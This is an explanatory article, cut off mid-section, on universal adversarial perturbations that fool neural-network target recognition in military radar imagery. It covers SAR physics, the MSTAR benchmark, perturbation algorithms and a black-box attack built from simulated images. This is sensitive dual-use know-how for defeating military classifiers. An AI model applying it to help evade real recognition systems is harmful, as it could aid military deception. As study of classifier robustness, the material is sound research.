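# Universal adversarial perturbations against radar target recognition in military imagery

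## Radar imaging, automatic target recognition and adversarial perturbations

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is a moving radar that combines many echoes into a detailed image of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. Armed forces use it to find and identify vehicles. One aircraft can collect more radar imagery than a staff of analysts can examine, so software examines much of it. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns a target type, such as a tank model, to an object in sensor data. Over the past decade, neural networks have become the usual method for ATR.

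A small, deliberately computed change to an image's pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can change how a neural network classifies the image. In the basic attack, the attacker computes a separate change for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes the network misclassify most images it is added to, whatever they show.

### How the radar forms an image

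A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) flies on an aircraft or a satellite and points sideways at the ground. It transmits a rapid series of microwave pulses and records their echoes. A processor must then use the echoes to work out each reflecting object's distance from the radar (range) and its position along the flight path (azimuth).

A radar measures range by timing its echoes, since those from nearer ground return first. Meyer (2025), in *Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar*, gives the smallest separation that a simple radar can resolve as half the pulse length, cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ the duration of the pulse. Separating two points 0.3 m apart would require a pulse of no more than two nanoseconds. Pulses that short are generally impractical, as Doerry and Dickey explain in *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*. Real systems send longer pulses that cover a wide band of frequencies,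 which lowers the peak power the transmitter needs. The processor then compresses the echoes, so the resolution depends on the bandwidth B instead of the pulse length and is about c/(2B).

Position along the path is harder to measure. A radar beam spreads with distance and is roughly λR/L wide for wavelength λ, distance R and antenna length L. In a NASA example, a 10 m antenna at an altitude of 1,000 km illuminates a patch 10 km across, and a plain radar cannot separate two objects inside that patch at the same range. A longer antenna would narrow the beam, but even moderate resolution often requires an antenna several hundred metres long.

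Carl Wiley, an engineer at the American company Goodyear, found a way around this in the early 1950s. An object ahead of the aircraft returns an echo at a slightly higher frequency and an object behind it at a slightly lower one, so the Doppler shift at any moment shows the object's position along the track. The method can also be treated as building a synthetic aperture, which is how synthetic aperture radar got its name. The radar records echoes from many points along its path, and the processor combines them as if one very long antenna had received them all. In NASA's example, the 10 m antenna acts as a virtual antenna 10 km long.

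The distance between the radar and an object changes as the aircraft passes, so the processor has to correct each echo for that change before adding the echoes together. Doerry and Dickey describe this as mathematical focusing. It works only because the radar records each echo's phase (where the wave is in its cycle) as well as its strength. Engineers call this coherent imaging.

The result resembles a black-and-white photograph, but brightness measures how much energy a surface sends back towards the antenna. Calm water and other smooth surfaces deflect the pulse away and appear black, while rough ground scatters it in all directions and appears grey. Metal corners give the strongest returns. In a radar image of an M35 army truck from *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997), the brightest spot is the corner where two walls of the truck bed meet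 its floor, because three surfaces at right angles reflect the pulse straight back. A vehicle therefore tends to appear as a handful of bright points, called scattering centres, with little outline. According to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar*, a reflector much smaller than the radar's resolution can still show up as a bright point if it lines up with the look direction.

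Height also distorts the image. A tall object blocks the pulse from reaching the ground directly behind it, which leaves a black radar shadow in the image. The top of a steep object can also be closer to the radar than its base, so its echo arrives first and the top appears in front of the base in the image. This effect is called layover.

Then there is speckle, the grainy multiplicative noise that coherent radar imaging produces. Meyer explains it with a meadow. One resolution cell of about 10 × 10 m contains thousands of small scatterers, all about equally strong but at slightly different distances, so their echoes arrive with random phases. In some cells they happen to reinforce one another and in others they cancel, and a perfectly even meadow comes out as salt and pepper. For a surface whose true reflectivity is σ₀, the intensity I of a pixel follows an exponential distribution:

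p(I | σ₀) = (1/σ₀) · exp(−I/σ₀)

The standard deviation of this distribution equals its mean, so the noise is multiplicative, and a patch twice as bright has noise twice as strong. The formula assumes that each cell contains many scatterers and that none dominates. At the fine resolution of military images, it should describe the grass around a vehicle better than the vehicle itself, where a few strong reflectors dominate.

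### Aspect angle and the human reader

The aspect angle is the direction from which the radar views the target. A small change in this angle may alter a radar image a good deal, whereas a photograph of a truck hardly changes if the photographer takes a few steps to one side. The radar image changes because a corner that faced the antenna no longer does so, and its bright point fades while another appears. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, note that even small changes in azimuth or in depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) can alter a target's dominant scattering centres. Images of the same vehicle type then vary more, which makes the types harder to tell apart. To deal with this, the classifier that Novak and colleagues built in the 1990s stored 72 reference templates per vehicle, one for every five degrees of a full circle.

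People, including professionals, also struggle with such images. In *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues tested 24 people at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that develops these radars. Eight were professional SAR analysts, eight were staff who regularly worked with the images, mostly radar engineers, and eight had no experience of them. Participants had up to 45 seconds to decide whether a pair of images contained a target, and half of the pairs did. The novices answered correctly in 56.9% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The regular users reached 70.0% and the analysts 74.4%, and the analysts took less than half as long as the novices. The groups were small, and the study bears only indirectly on target recognition because one image in each pair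 showed changes between two passes of the radar and nobody had to name a vehicle type.

The volume of imagery is the other reason for automation. Novak and colleagues describe SAIP, a system that DARPA, the US defence research agency, developed in the 1990s to help analysts with radar images. In a typical conflict, they write, seven analysts and a supervisor took about thirty minutes to produce a target report. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could produce one within five minutes. Novak and colleagues expected the Global Hawk drone to image 140,000 km² a day at a resolution of 1 m, or 140 billion resolution cells. These figures come from the system's developers and are nearly thirty years old, but the pressure on analysts has presumably grown since.

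In SAIP, a detector first scans the large image for objects that stand out from the background. The software cuts a small image (a "chip") around each one, measures it, and discards the chips that look like trees or buildings. A classifier then compares each remaining chip with its stored vehicle types, and an analyst reviews the answer. *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) explains that algorithms can search large volumes of imagery in great detail but have little ability to put it into context, so people supply the context. Most research on universal perturbations attacks the classifier and assumes that the detector has already found the target.

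### The MSTAR task

Nearly all of this research uses one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). MSTAR was a 1990s US programme funded by DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the name now usually means the public images it produced. Sandia's airborne radar collected them in X-band, at 9.6 GHz, a wavelength of about 3 cm. Masarik (2022) gives the bandwidth as about 600 MHz, which by the formula above allows a range resolution of 0.25 m at best. The usual figure for the finished images is 0.3 m, or one foot.

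Resolution at this level matters a great deal for telling vehicles apart. When Novak and colleagues ran their template classifier on MSTAR data, it correctly classified 93.9% of test images at 0.3 m, 84.1% at 0.5 m and only 45.4% at 1 m. Small changes to a vehicle also mattered, even at 0.3 m. The classifier returned "unknown" for 39 of 255 images of a T-72 tank with fuel drums on its rear, compared with 4 of 251 images of a T-72 without side skirts.

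The public benchmark has ten vehicle types. Two are tanks (T-62 and T-72) and four are lighter armoured vehicles (BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2). The others are a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7). Each image chip measures 128 × 128 pixels in the usual version and contains one vehicle. The images show each vehicle from all sides, in steps of about one degree, at several depression angles.

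In the standard split, researchers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Novak and colleagues already used this split in 1997. The test images are new to the network but differ from the training images by only two degrees of depression. Zhou and colleagues report that recent methods score so high on MSTAR that the benchmark is close to saturation. This makes attacks easier to study, because almost every error after an attack is due to the attack. However, the scores may not reflect how well the networks would perform with radars in the field.

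*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack for SAR Target Recognition* (Bowen Peng, Bo Peng and colleagues, 2022) tests eight networks that recur in this literature. Seven come from work on ordinary photographs. AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 are general-purpose designs, while MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and SqueezeNet are lightweight ones that suit drones and other platforms with little computing power. The eighth, AConvNet, is also lightweight but was designed specifically for radar target recognition. Each network takes the chip as a grey-scale image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and gives a score to each of ten vehicle types. The type with the highest score is the network's answer.

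### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

Write x for a chip, y for the true vehicle type and f(x) for the network's answer. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that differs only slightly from x but that the network misclassifies:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The perturbation δ is a grid of small numbers that the attacker adds to the image pixel by pixel, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value in that grid. The condition therefore limits the change in each pixel to at most ε, the perturbation budget, but does not limit how many pixels change.

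Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013. In that original form the attacker picks δ after seeing x, and a different image needs a different δ. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with the first demonstration, in 2017, that one δ can serve for most images. The universal problem is to find a single δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε such that

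f(x + δ) ≠ y for most x

The formula hardly changes, but the task becomes much harder because the same δ has to cause misclassification of both a tank seen from the front and a bulldozer seen from the side. Peng and colleagues crop the chips to 88 × 88 pixels before classification, so δ consists of 7,744 numbers, each between −ε and ε.

Peng and colleagues set the perturbation budget ε to 16/255, which lets each pixel change by up to 16 grey levels on a 255-level scale, or about 6%. Research on photographs customarily uses 10/255, according to Zhang and colleagues, so success rates from the two fields are not directly comparable. Such a budget is supposed to keep the change invisible, and Peng and colleagues find perturbed chips hard to tell from clean ones by eye without the originals for comparison. The change is probably easier to hide in radar images than in photographs, because radar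 images contain speckle and people already have trouble interpreting them. Unlike speckle, which grows with brightness, δ adds the same amount to dark grass as to bright metal, so it changes dark areas more in proportion.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) = t, where t is a class the attacker chose beforehand. For example, a targeted attack might aim to have every vehicle classified as a truck. Most universal attacks on radar images are untargeted, and "universal perturbation" on its own usually means an untargeted one.

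The standard measure of success is the fooling ratio, which many papers call the attack success rate. It is the share of initially well-classified test images that are misclassified once the perturbation is added. Zhang and colleagues instead count every image for which the network's prediction changes, including those it misclassified to begin with, while the formula in Peng and colleagues counts every prediction that differs from the true type. All three definitions give the same result in Peng and colleagues' study, because the eight networks correctly classified all 1,000 test images, 100 for each vehicle type, before the attack. For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues use the share of images classified as the target class t. On a test set with ten equally large classes, a tenth of the images already belong to t, so a targeted ratio of 10% can occur even if the perturbation has no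 effect.

A fooling ratio also needs a baseline. Peng and colleagues added random noise to the same chips, changing no pixel by more than 16/255. The noise changed the predicted class for 72.9% of the images with ShuffleNetV2, 62.9% with DenseNet121, 0.2% with SqueezeNet and none with AConvNet. A high fooling ratio against ShuffleNetV2 may therefore reflect the network's sensitivity to almost any disturbance, while the same ratio against AConvNet would be strong evidence that the particular pattern matters.

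### What the attacker knows

To compute δ, an attacker needs to find out how a network's scores respond to changes in the pixels. The difficulty depends on the attacker's access to the victim model, the recognition network the attacker wants to mislead. Without direct access, the attacker can instead compute δ on a surrogate model, a network the attacker owns. The attack then depends on transfer, the success of a perturbation against a model it was not computed on.

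| Attacker's access | What the attacker has | How the attacker gets a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Full access ("white-box") | The victim's architecture and parameters, and usually its training data | Computes it directly on the victim |
| Queries only | The victim's answers to images that the attacker submits | Tries many variations and keeps those that change the answers |
| Surrogate trained on the victim's data | The training images, but not the model | Trains a surrogate on them, computes the perturbation there and relies on transfer |
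| Public facts only ("fully black-box") | The radar's frequency, imaging mode and resolution, and open information about the vehicles | Has to produce training images first, then proceeds as in the row above |

Papers often use "black-box" for any of the last three rows, although the rows differ greatly. An attacker in the third row has access to the same images that were used to train the victim model. Peng and colleagues write that all earlier work on adversarial attacks against SAR recognition assumed such access, and they object that this contradicts an application in which the other side does not cooperate.

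The objection is sound. Anyone who pays can query a commercial image-recognition service, and its makers may well have trained it on public photographs. A military recognition system has no public interface, its owner keeps the model and the library of target signatures secret, and outsiders do not see its outputs. An adversary is therefore left with roughly the knowledge in the last row of the table. They may know or infer the frequency band, the imaging mode and the approximate resolution, and can find out what the vehicles look like. Espionage, captured equipment or a leaked dataset could give an attacker the knowledge listed in a higher row, and an owner who trained a well-known network on MSTAR would give away some of it. But an attacker cannot count on any of this, and an attack that needs only the knowledge in the last row also works for attackers who know more.

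The last row also gives the attacker a reason to prefer a universal perturbation to an image-specific one. To compute an image-specific δ, the attacker needs x, which the opponent's radar forms during a pass whose time and direction the attacker does not control. Even a change of a few degrees in aspect angle would produce a different x. The attacker can compute a universal perturbation once, in advance, on a surrogate model, and the attack then only requires adding it to x.

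The weak point of the scenario is adding δ to the image. Most experiments are digital attacks, in which the researchers add δ to finished images on their own computers. An attacker who cannot query the opponent's system usually cannot edit its image files either, and would have to introduce the pattern earlier, through objects in the scene or through the radar echoes.

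## How one perturbation is computed for many images

To compute a universal perturbation, an attacker keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the pattern δ. The network's gradients guide the adjustment by showing how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The established algorithms differ mainly in the kind of error they are designed to cause and the number of images they need.

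### A two-class example

A linear classifier with two classes shows why changes of a few grey levels can decide the outcome. Suppose it separates tanks from trucks with the score

s(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. A positive score means "tank" and a negative score "truck". Adding δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image shows. Within the budget, the largest increase comes from adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. This pattern is δ = ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|.

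For a radar chip of 88 × 88 = 7,744 pixels, with weights that all have a magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 16/255 ≈ 0.063, the pattern raises the score by 7,744 × 0.01 × 0.063 ≈ 4.9. If random noise instead adds or subtracts ε at each pixel with equal probability, the pixels' contributions mostly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of ε·√(Σwᵢ²) ≈ 0.055. The computed pattern therefore shifts the score 88 times as much as typical noise of the same strength. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image size.

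The pattern raises every image's score by about 4.9. A truck with a score of −3 ends up at about +1.9 and becomes a "tank", but a tank with a score of +3 ends up at +7.9 and stays a tank. The reverse pattern, −ε·sign(w), can only turn tanks into trucks. If the test set contains equal numbers of both, neither pattern can fool the classifier on more than half of the images. In a linear classifier with ten classes, δ adds a fixed amount to the score of each class, and the class that gains most keeps all the images it already had. If the ten classes are equally large, the limit is therefore 90%. The class that gains most also tends to collect images from the others.

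Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to their nearly linear behaviour around any given image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, object that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. They also doubt explanations based on the number of pixels, since researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on large images. The linear example still shows how tiny changes add up, but in a real network the gradient differs from image to image, so the attacker has to search for a δ that works for most images.

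### Adding up the smallest steps

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, the preprint of their 2017 conference paper, gave the first algorithm for this search. Later papers call it DeepFool-UAP. It starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time:

1. Add the current δ to the image x. If this already changes the network's prediction, go to the next image.
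2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that carries x + δ across the nearest decision boundary, which is the border where the network's answer changes. An older image-specific attack, DeepFool, does this by repeatedly stepping at right angles to an approximation of the boundary.
3. Add the extra change to δ and project the result back into the budget. With a limit on each pixel, this means setting values above ε to ε and values below −ε to −ε.

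The algorithm passes through the image set until the fooling ratio reaches a chosen target. It usually needs several passes, because a step that fools one image, or the projection after it, can stop the perturbation from fooling another.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed each pattern on 10,000 photographs with ε = 10/255 and measured its effect on 50,000 others. The patterns changed CaffeNet's prediction for 93.3% of the new photographs and VGG16's for 78.3%. A pattern computed on only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Processing the photographs in a different order gave a different pattern each time. The normalised inner product of any two of these patterns was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction, so a network has many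 universal perturbations.

DeepFool-UAP is slow because it solves a separate problem for each image, one at a time. The smallest step for one image also may not be the most useful for the whole set. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Dai and Shu raised the fooling rate by 9% by choosing steps that point in a similar direction to the previous one.

### Gradient steps on batches of images

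The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues treats δ like the weights of a network and trains it in the same way. Later papers call this method DF-UAP, for "dominant feature". At each step, the algorithm draws a small random batch of images, adds δ to all of them, averages the gradient of a loss over the batch and updates δ with a standard optimiser. It then rescales δ so that its largest value equals ε. For untargeted patterns, the loss is

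L = max( z_y(x + δ) − max_{i≠y} z_i(x + δ), −κ )

where z_i is the network's raw score (logit) for class i, and y is the true class. The attacker minimises L. The difference inside the brackets is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival, and minimising it pushes the true class into second place or lower. Once the true class trails by κ, the image stops contributing to the gradient and the remaining effort goes into images that still resist.

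Other papers usually describe DF-UAP as raising a classification loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. This has the same aim as minimising the margin above, but the loss must be maximised instead. An implementation with the wrong sign would produce a pattern that makes the network more certain of the right answers. Peng and colleagues use cross-entropy in their radar experiments and say that they follow the original paper, but the original uses the margin for untargeted patterns and reports that cross-entropy gives lower fooling ratios for targeted ones.

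CosSim-UAP needs no labels. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, compare the network's full list of scores before and after adding δ:

L = z(x)·z(x + δ) / (‖z(x)‖ ‖z(x + δ)‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two score vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The algorithm minimises it to drive the output away from what it was for the clean image. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) also describes the loss as decreasing similarity. Peng and colleagues, however, write that the method maximises the similarity, which would tend to preserve the predictions. Their CosSim patterns did fool radar networks, so the error is probably in the wording, not the code. The confusion may come from a variant in the original paper that maximises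 the cosine similarity between the scores for δ alone and those for x + δ. That variant did worse on four of five networks.

With 1,000 batch steps, CosSim-UAP takes about a minute on one graphics processor, compared with several hours for DeepFool-UAP. It also needs few images. Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern on only 32 photographs, which they rotated, cropped and flipped at random to prevent overfitting, and it fooled VGG16 on 93.5% of test photographs.

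### Patterns from no images at all

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, dispensed with images. A convolutional network consists of layers of filters, and each filter gives a strong output, or activation, where it finds a particular feature in its input. Fast Feature Fool feeds the network nothing but δ and adjusts δ until the filters in every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible. When the attacker later adds δ to a real image, the spurious activations mix with the genuine ones, and the damage accumulates from layer to layer. The loss is

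L = −log( l̄₁(δ) · l̄₂(δ) · … · l̄_K(δ) )

where l̄ᵢ(δ) is the mean activation of layer i and K is the number of layers. The attacker minimises L, and because of the minus sign this raises the activations. Mopuri and Garg found that the product gave stronger patterns than a sum. Two layers with activations of 4 and 4 have the same sum as layers with 7 and 1, but their product is 16 instead of 7, so the product favours patterns that disturb all layers.

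GD-UAP is the successor to Fast Feature Fool. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the mean activation with the Euclidean norm of each layer's activations and kept the minus sign:

L = −log( ‖l₁(δ)‖₂ · ‖l₂(δ)‖₂ · … · ‖l_K(δ)‖₂ )

Many pixels of δ soon reach ±ε, after which further steps have little effect. Whenever δ saturates in this way, GD-UAP halves all its values and then continues.

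A second difficulty is that δ alone spans only ±10 grey levels, while the images it is later added to span 0 to 255. To address this, Mopuri and colleagues added δ to Gaussian noise with the mean and range of real images. On GoogLeNet, this raised the fooling ratio from 58.6% to 71.4%, and using real training images instead raised it to 83.5%. Even the version without training images uses 1,000 unrelated photographs to decide when to stop.

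A perturbation that does not depend on training images should lose less of its effect when the target network was trained on different ones. Mopuri and Garg tested this by computing perturbations on networks trained on ImageNet and applying them to networks of the same design trained on pictures of places. For VGG16, the fooling ratio changed by 4.0 percentage points with their method, Fast Feature Fool, and by 18.9 with DeepFool-UAP. They consider this a clear advantage for Fast Feature Fool, but its fooling ratio started at 47.1%, compared with 78.3% for DeepFool-UAP. If both changes were decreases, DeepFool-UAP still fooled more images in the new setting.

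Artificial images that share some statistics with real ones may be the best substitute for them. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues ran CosSim-UAP on computer-made jigsaw images, which are locally smooth but mix coarse and fine detail. The resulting perturbations fooled five networks on an average of 84.1% of photographs, compared with 67.9% with Gaussian noise instead of jigsaws. Zhang and colleagues also tried a plain checkerboard as the perturbation, which requires neither images nor a network. With a larger budget of ε = 0.1, about 25 grey levels, it cut the average accuracy of eight networks to 25.3%, while a noise pattern left it at 67.3%. More recent gains have been small. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports an average fooling ratio of 70.1% on networks other than the one used to compute the perturbation, against 69.6% for TRM-UAP,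 another data-free method.

### Generator networks

An attacker can also train a second network, a generator, to output the pattern. The generator turns random numbers into an image, which the attacker scales to fit the budget and adds to each image in a training batch. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase the classifier's errors, while the classifier's own weights stay fixed.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes several such methods from 2018. GAP, by Poursaeed and colleagues, transforms a random input into a universal or an image-specific perturbation. NAG, by Mopuri and colleagues, adapts the generative adversarial network, in which a generator is normally trained against a second network that evaluates its output. NAG replaces that second network with the frozen classifier. One part of the loss lowers the classifier's confidence in its original predictions, and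 the other increases the differences between the internal features that different perturbations produce. The trained generator can produce many different universal perturbations, but the method requires training this extra network.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, applied a generator to ordinary overhead photographs in 38 classes. Their formula minimises the loss over the generator's weights, but they describe the aim as finding the pattern that maximises the loss. In a second stage, they strengthened the pattern in the regions that most influence the classifier's output and weakened it elsewhere. For VGG16, this reduced the overall size of the pattern by about a sixth, and the success rate stayed at about 96%.

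The table compares the methods on ImageNet photographs, with ε = 10/255 and full access to the network. The figures come from the original papers and from the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues; those for random noise are from Mopuri and colleagues.

| Method | Images used | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 10.3% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| DeepFool-UAP | Training images | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
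| GAP (generator) | Training images | 82.7% | 83.7% | 80.1% | – |
| NAG (generator) | Training images | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| DF-UAP | Training images with labels | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| CosSim-UAP | Training images without labels | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | – |
| GD-UAP | Gaussian noise | 71.4% | 63.1% | 64.7% | 37.3% |
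| CosSim-UAP | Artificial jigsaws | 87.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% |

Optimising the perturbation directly on batches matches or beats the generators on all four networks and takes less effort. Working without real images reduces the perturbation's effectiveness most on ResNet152, the deepest network in the table.

### Why one pattern can fool most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to the geometry of a network's decision boundaries. For each of many photographs, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes CaffeNet's prediction. This vector is perpendicular to the decision boundary near the photograph, so it gives the boundary's orientation there. The vectors would all lie along a single line in a two-class linear classifier, and would point in all directions if the boundaries near different photographs were unrelated.

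They arranged the vectors in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The values fell much faster than they did for random vectors, so relatively few directions account for most of the boundary orientations. They then added a random vector from within the 100 leading directions to new photographs, and it fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the full space fooled it on 10%, and the computed universal perturbation fooled it on about 85%.

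This is good evidence that boundaries near different images are related, and it explains why a pattern computed on a few hundred images works on thousands of others. It does not explain the large gap between 38% and 85%, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute to the algorithm's choice of a particularly effective direction. They claim only that the shared directions are part of the explanation. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli's group later found that boundaries that curve in a particular way explain universal perturbations better than flat ones.

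A universal perturbation is also much larger than the smallest perturbation that would fool a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool a typical photograph, ten times that of their universal perturbation. By their formula, the noise is about √d times as long as the smallest image-specific perturbation, where d is the number of pixel values. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the universal perturbation is roughly forty times as large as the smallest image-specific one.

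The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues starts from the network's output instead. In its account, a universal perturbation contains features that the network recognises more strongly than those of the image, and the image acts as background noise. To test this, they gave VGG19 a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the three lists of 1,000 scores. For a perturbation designed to make the network classify every image as a sea lion, the scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph. Image-specific perturbations gave the opposite result, with their own scores correlating only weakly with those for the sum, so they seem to work only in combination with their image.

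If images are merely noise to the pattern, the choice of images used to compute it should not matter much. Zhang and colleagues found that targeted patterns for eight classes worked almost as well when computed on three unrelated photograph collections as when computed on ImageNet. Plain white images and Gaussian noise did worse, so the images do need some of the structure of real photographs. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) adds evidence by showing that most of a pattern's effect comes from small regions that a person can recognise as parts of the target class. Ordinary adversarial perturbations have no such regions.

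Much of this evidence concerns targeted patterns, whereas most radar attacks are untargeted. For an untargeted pattern, the 2020 paper found that the perturbation still had more influence than the image, but less clearly. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues examined the untargeted case more closely, and found that the classes VGG16 scored highest for the pattern alone were almost the same as those it scored highest on average for the perturbed photographs. In the first few layers, the response to a perturbed photograph was more similar to the response to the clean one, but in most of the deeper layers it was more similar to the response to the pattern. The similarity to the pattern's response and the fooling ratio both rose as the algorithm improved the pattern.

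That correlation does not prove that dominance causes the errors. If dominance were the cause, the CosSim variant that directly maximises the similarity between the pattern's scores and those of the perturbed image should have been the stronger attack, but it was weaker on most networks. The theory also does not explain how such a faint pattern comes to dominate. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a possible explanation, which is that networks are highly sensitive to fine, high-frequency detail that people barely notice.

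The two explanations differ over dominant labels, the few classes into which most perturbed images fall. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a push in almost any direction ends in one of them. In the 2021 paper, one pattern made VGG16 classify 90.1% of test photographs as "brain coral". Random noise changed 42.7% of the predictions, but VGG16 then classified only 0.1% of the photographs as brain coral, about what chance would give among 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on photographs of a single class, the dominant label changed with the class they chose. Both results are evidence against large regions, but not against related boundaries in general.

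Some images resist almost every pattern. Two patterns for VGG16 failed on 1,282 and 1,307 of 50,000 photographs, and 1,028 photographs were in both groups. If the failures were independent, the overlap would be about 34. The resistant photographs tended to contain strong edges or repeated textures, which fits the view that a pattern has to compete with the image's features.

In the linear example, the two explanations are equivalent, because the sign pattern follows the direction in which the boundary faces and is also the feature to which the classifier responds most strongly. For deep networks, the feature explanation has the advantage of predicting that unrelated photographs can replace the training data, while the geometric explanation better explains why so few images are enough. The evidence for both comes from networks trained on photographs.

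### First uses on radar images

Research on radar images began with image-specific attacks. According to Peng and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed that neural networks for SAR target recognition are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and Du and colleagues later used generative networks to compute such attacks faster. Universal perturbations reached the field about five years after Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' preprint, when L. Wang and three co-authors presented *Universal adversarial perturbation of SAR images for deep learning based target classification* at a 2021 electronics conference. According to Wang and colleagues, who cite the paper in their work on overhead photographs, it applied DeepFool-UAP to radar images and confirmed that the attack works on them.

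In 2022, Peng and colleagues reimplemented DeepFool-UAP, DF-UAP, CosSim-UAP, Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP for target recognition in radar chips. Of the two image-free methods, they concentrated on GD-UAP because it did slightly better. They computed the patterns on networks trained with simulated radar images and tested them on MSTAR. Generator networks such as TUAN and ULAN have also been designed for universal attacks on radar images.

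## Building a perturbation without the victim's model or data

In August 2022, Bowen Peng, Bo Peng, Shaowei Yong and Li Liu of China's National University of Defense Technology published a method for computing a universal perturbation for radar images using only public information. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* calls the method the fully black-box universal attack (FBUA).

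The attacker simulates radar images of vehicles from public information about the sensor, trains a surrogate network on them, and then uses an existing algorithm to compute the perturbation on the surrogate. Most of this was routine by 2022, but it was still unclear whether a perturbation computed from simulated images would have any effect on networks trained on real ones.

### Simulating the radar images

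The simulated images came from SARSIM, a public dataset that other researchers had built from public information about MSTAR. It starts from CAD models, the three-dimensional computer drawings that engineers use. Software turns each model into radar images in four steps:

1. An electromagnetic solver calculates how strongly the vehicle reflects the radar's frequency back to the sensor at a given azimuth and depression angle.
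2. Statistical models add thermal noise and a background of grass, road or a mixture of the two.
3. The software projects rays from the sensor to each scatterer to work out what lies in shadow.
4. A focusing algorithm, time-domain back-projection, forms the image. For every pixel, it adds up the echoes whose delay matches the distance from the radar to that point on the ground.

SARSIM covers seven types of ground target, with two models of each, at depression angles from 15° to 45°. Peng and colleagues used ten of these models, two each of bulldozers, tanks, trucks, Humvees and cars. The dataset has a view every 5° of azimuth, or 72 per model. With three backgrounds, this gives 216 images per model and 2,160 for all ten. The MSTAR training set has 2,747 images, and its views are about five times as closely spaced in azimuth.

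These vehicles differ from those in MSTAR. The benchmark contains no cars or Humvees, and six of its ten types are armoured carriers, a howitzer or an anti-aircraft gun, none of which were in the surrogates' training data. Only the two tanks, the truck and the bulldozer have counterparts there of the same general kind. The attack therefore does not depend on knowing which types the victim model classifies, which makes its success more surprising.

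In other respects the simulation fits MSTAR closely. Its makers set out to imitate that sensor, and Peng and colleagues trained their surrogates on images at the same 17° depression angle as the victims' training images. They chose SARSIM partly because earlier research had shown that it carries useful information about MSTAR targets. An attacker without real images could not check this and would have to trust the simulator.

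### Surrogates, victims and test images

Peng and colleagues trained eight network architectures on the simulated images to serve as surrogates, and the same eight on real MSTAR images to serve as victims. The surrogates were 92.8% to 96.6% accurate on simulated images, and the victims were 96.3% to 98.1% accurate on real ones. The surrogates' accuracy on MSTAR cannot be meaningfully measured because their ten classes do not include targets such as the T-72 or BTR-60.

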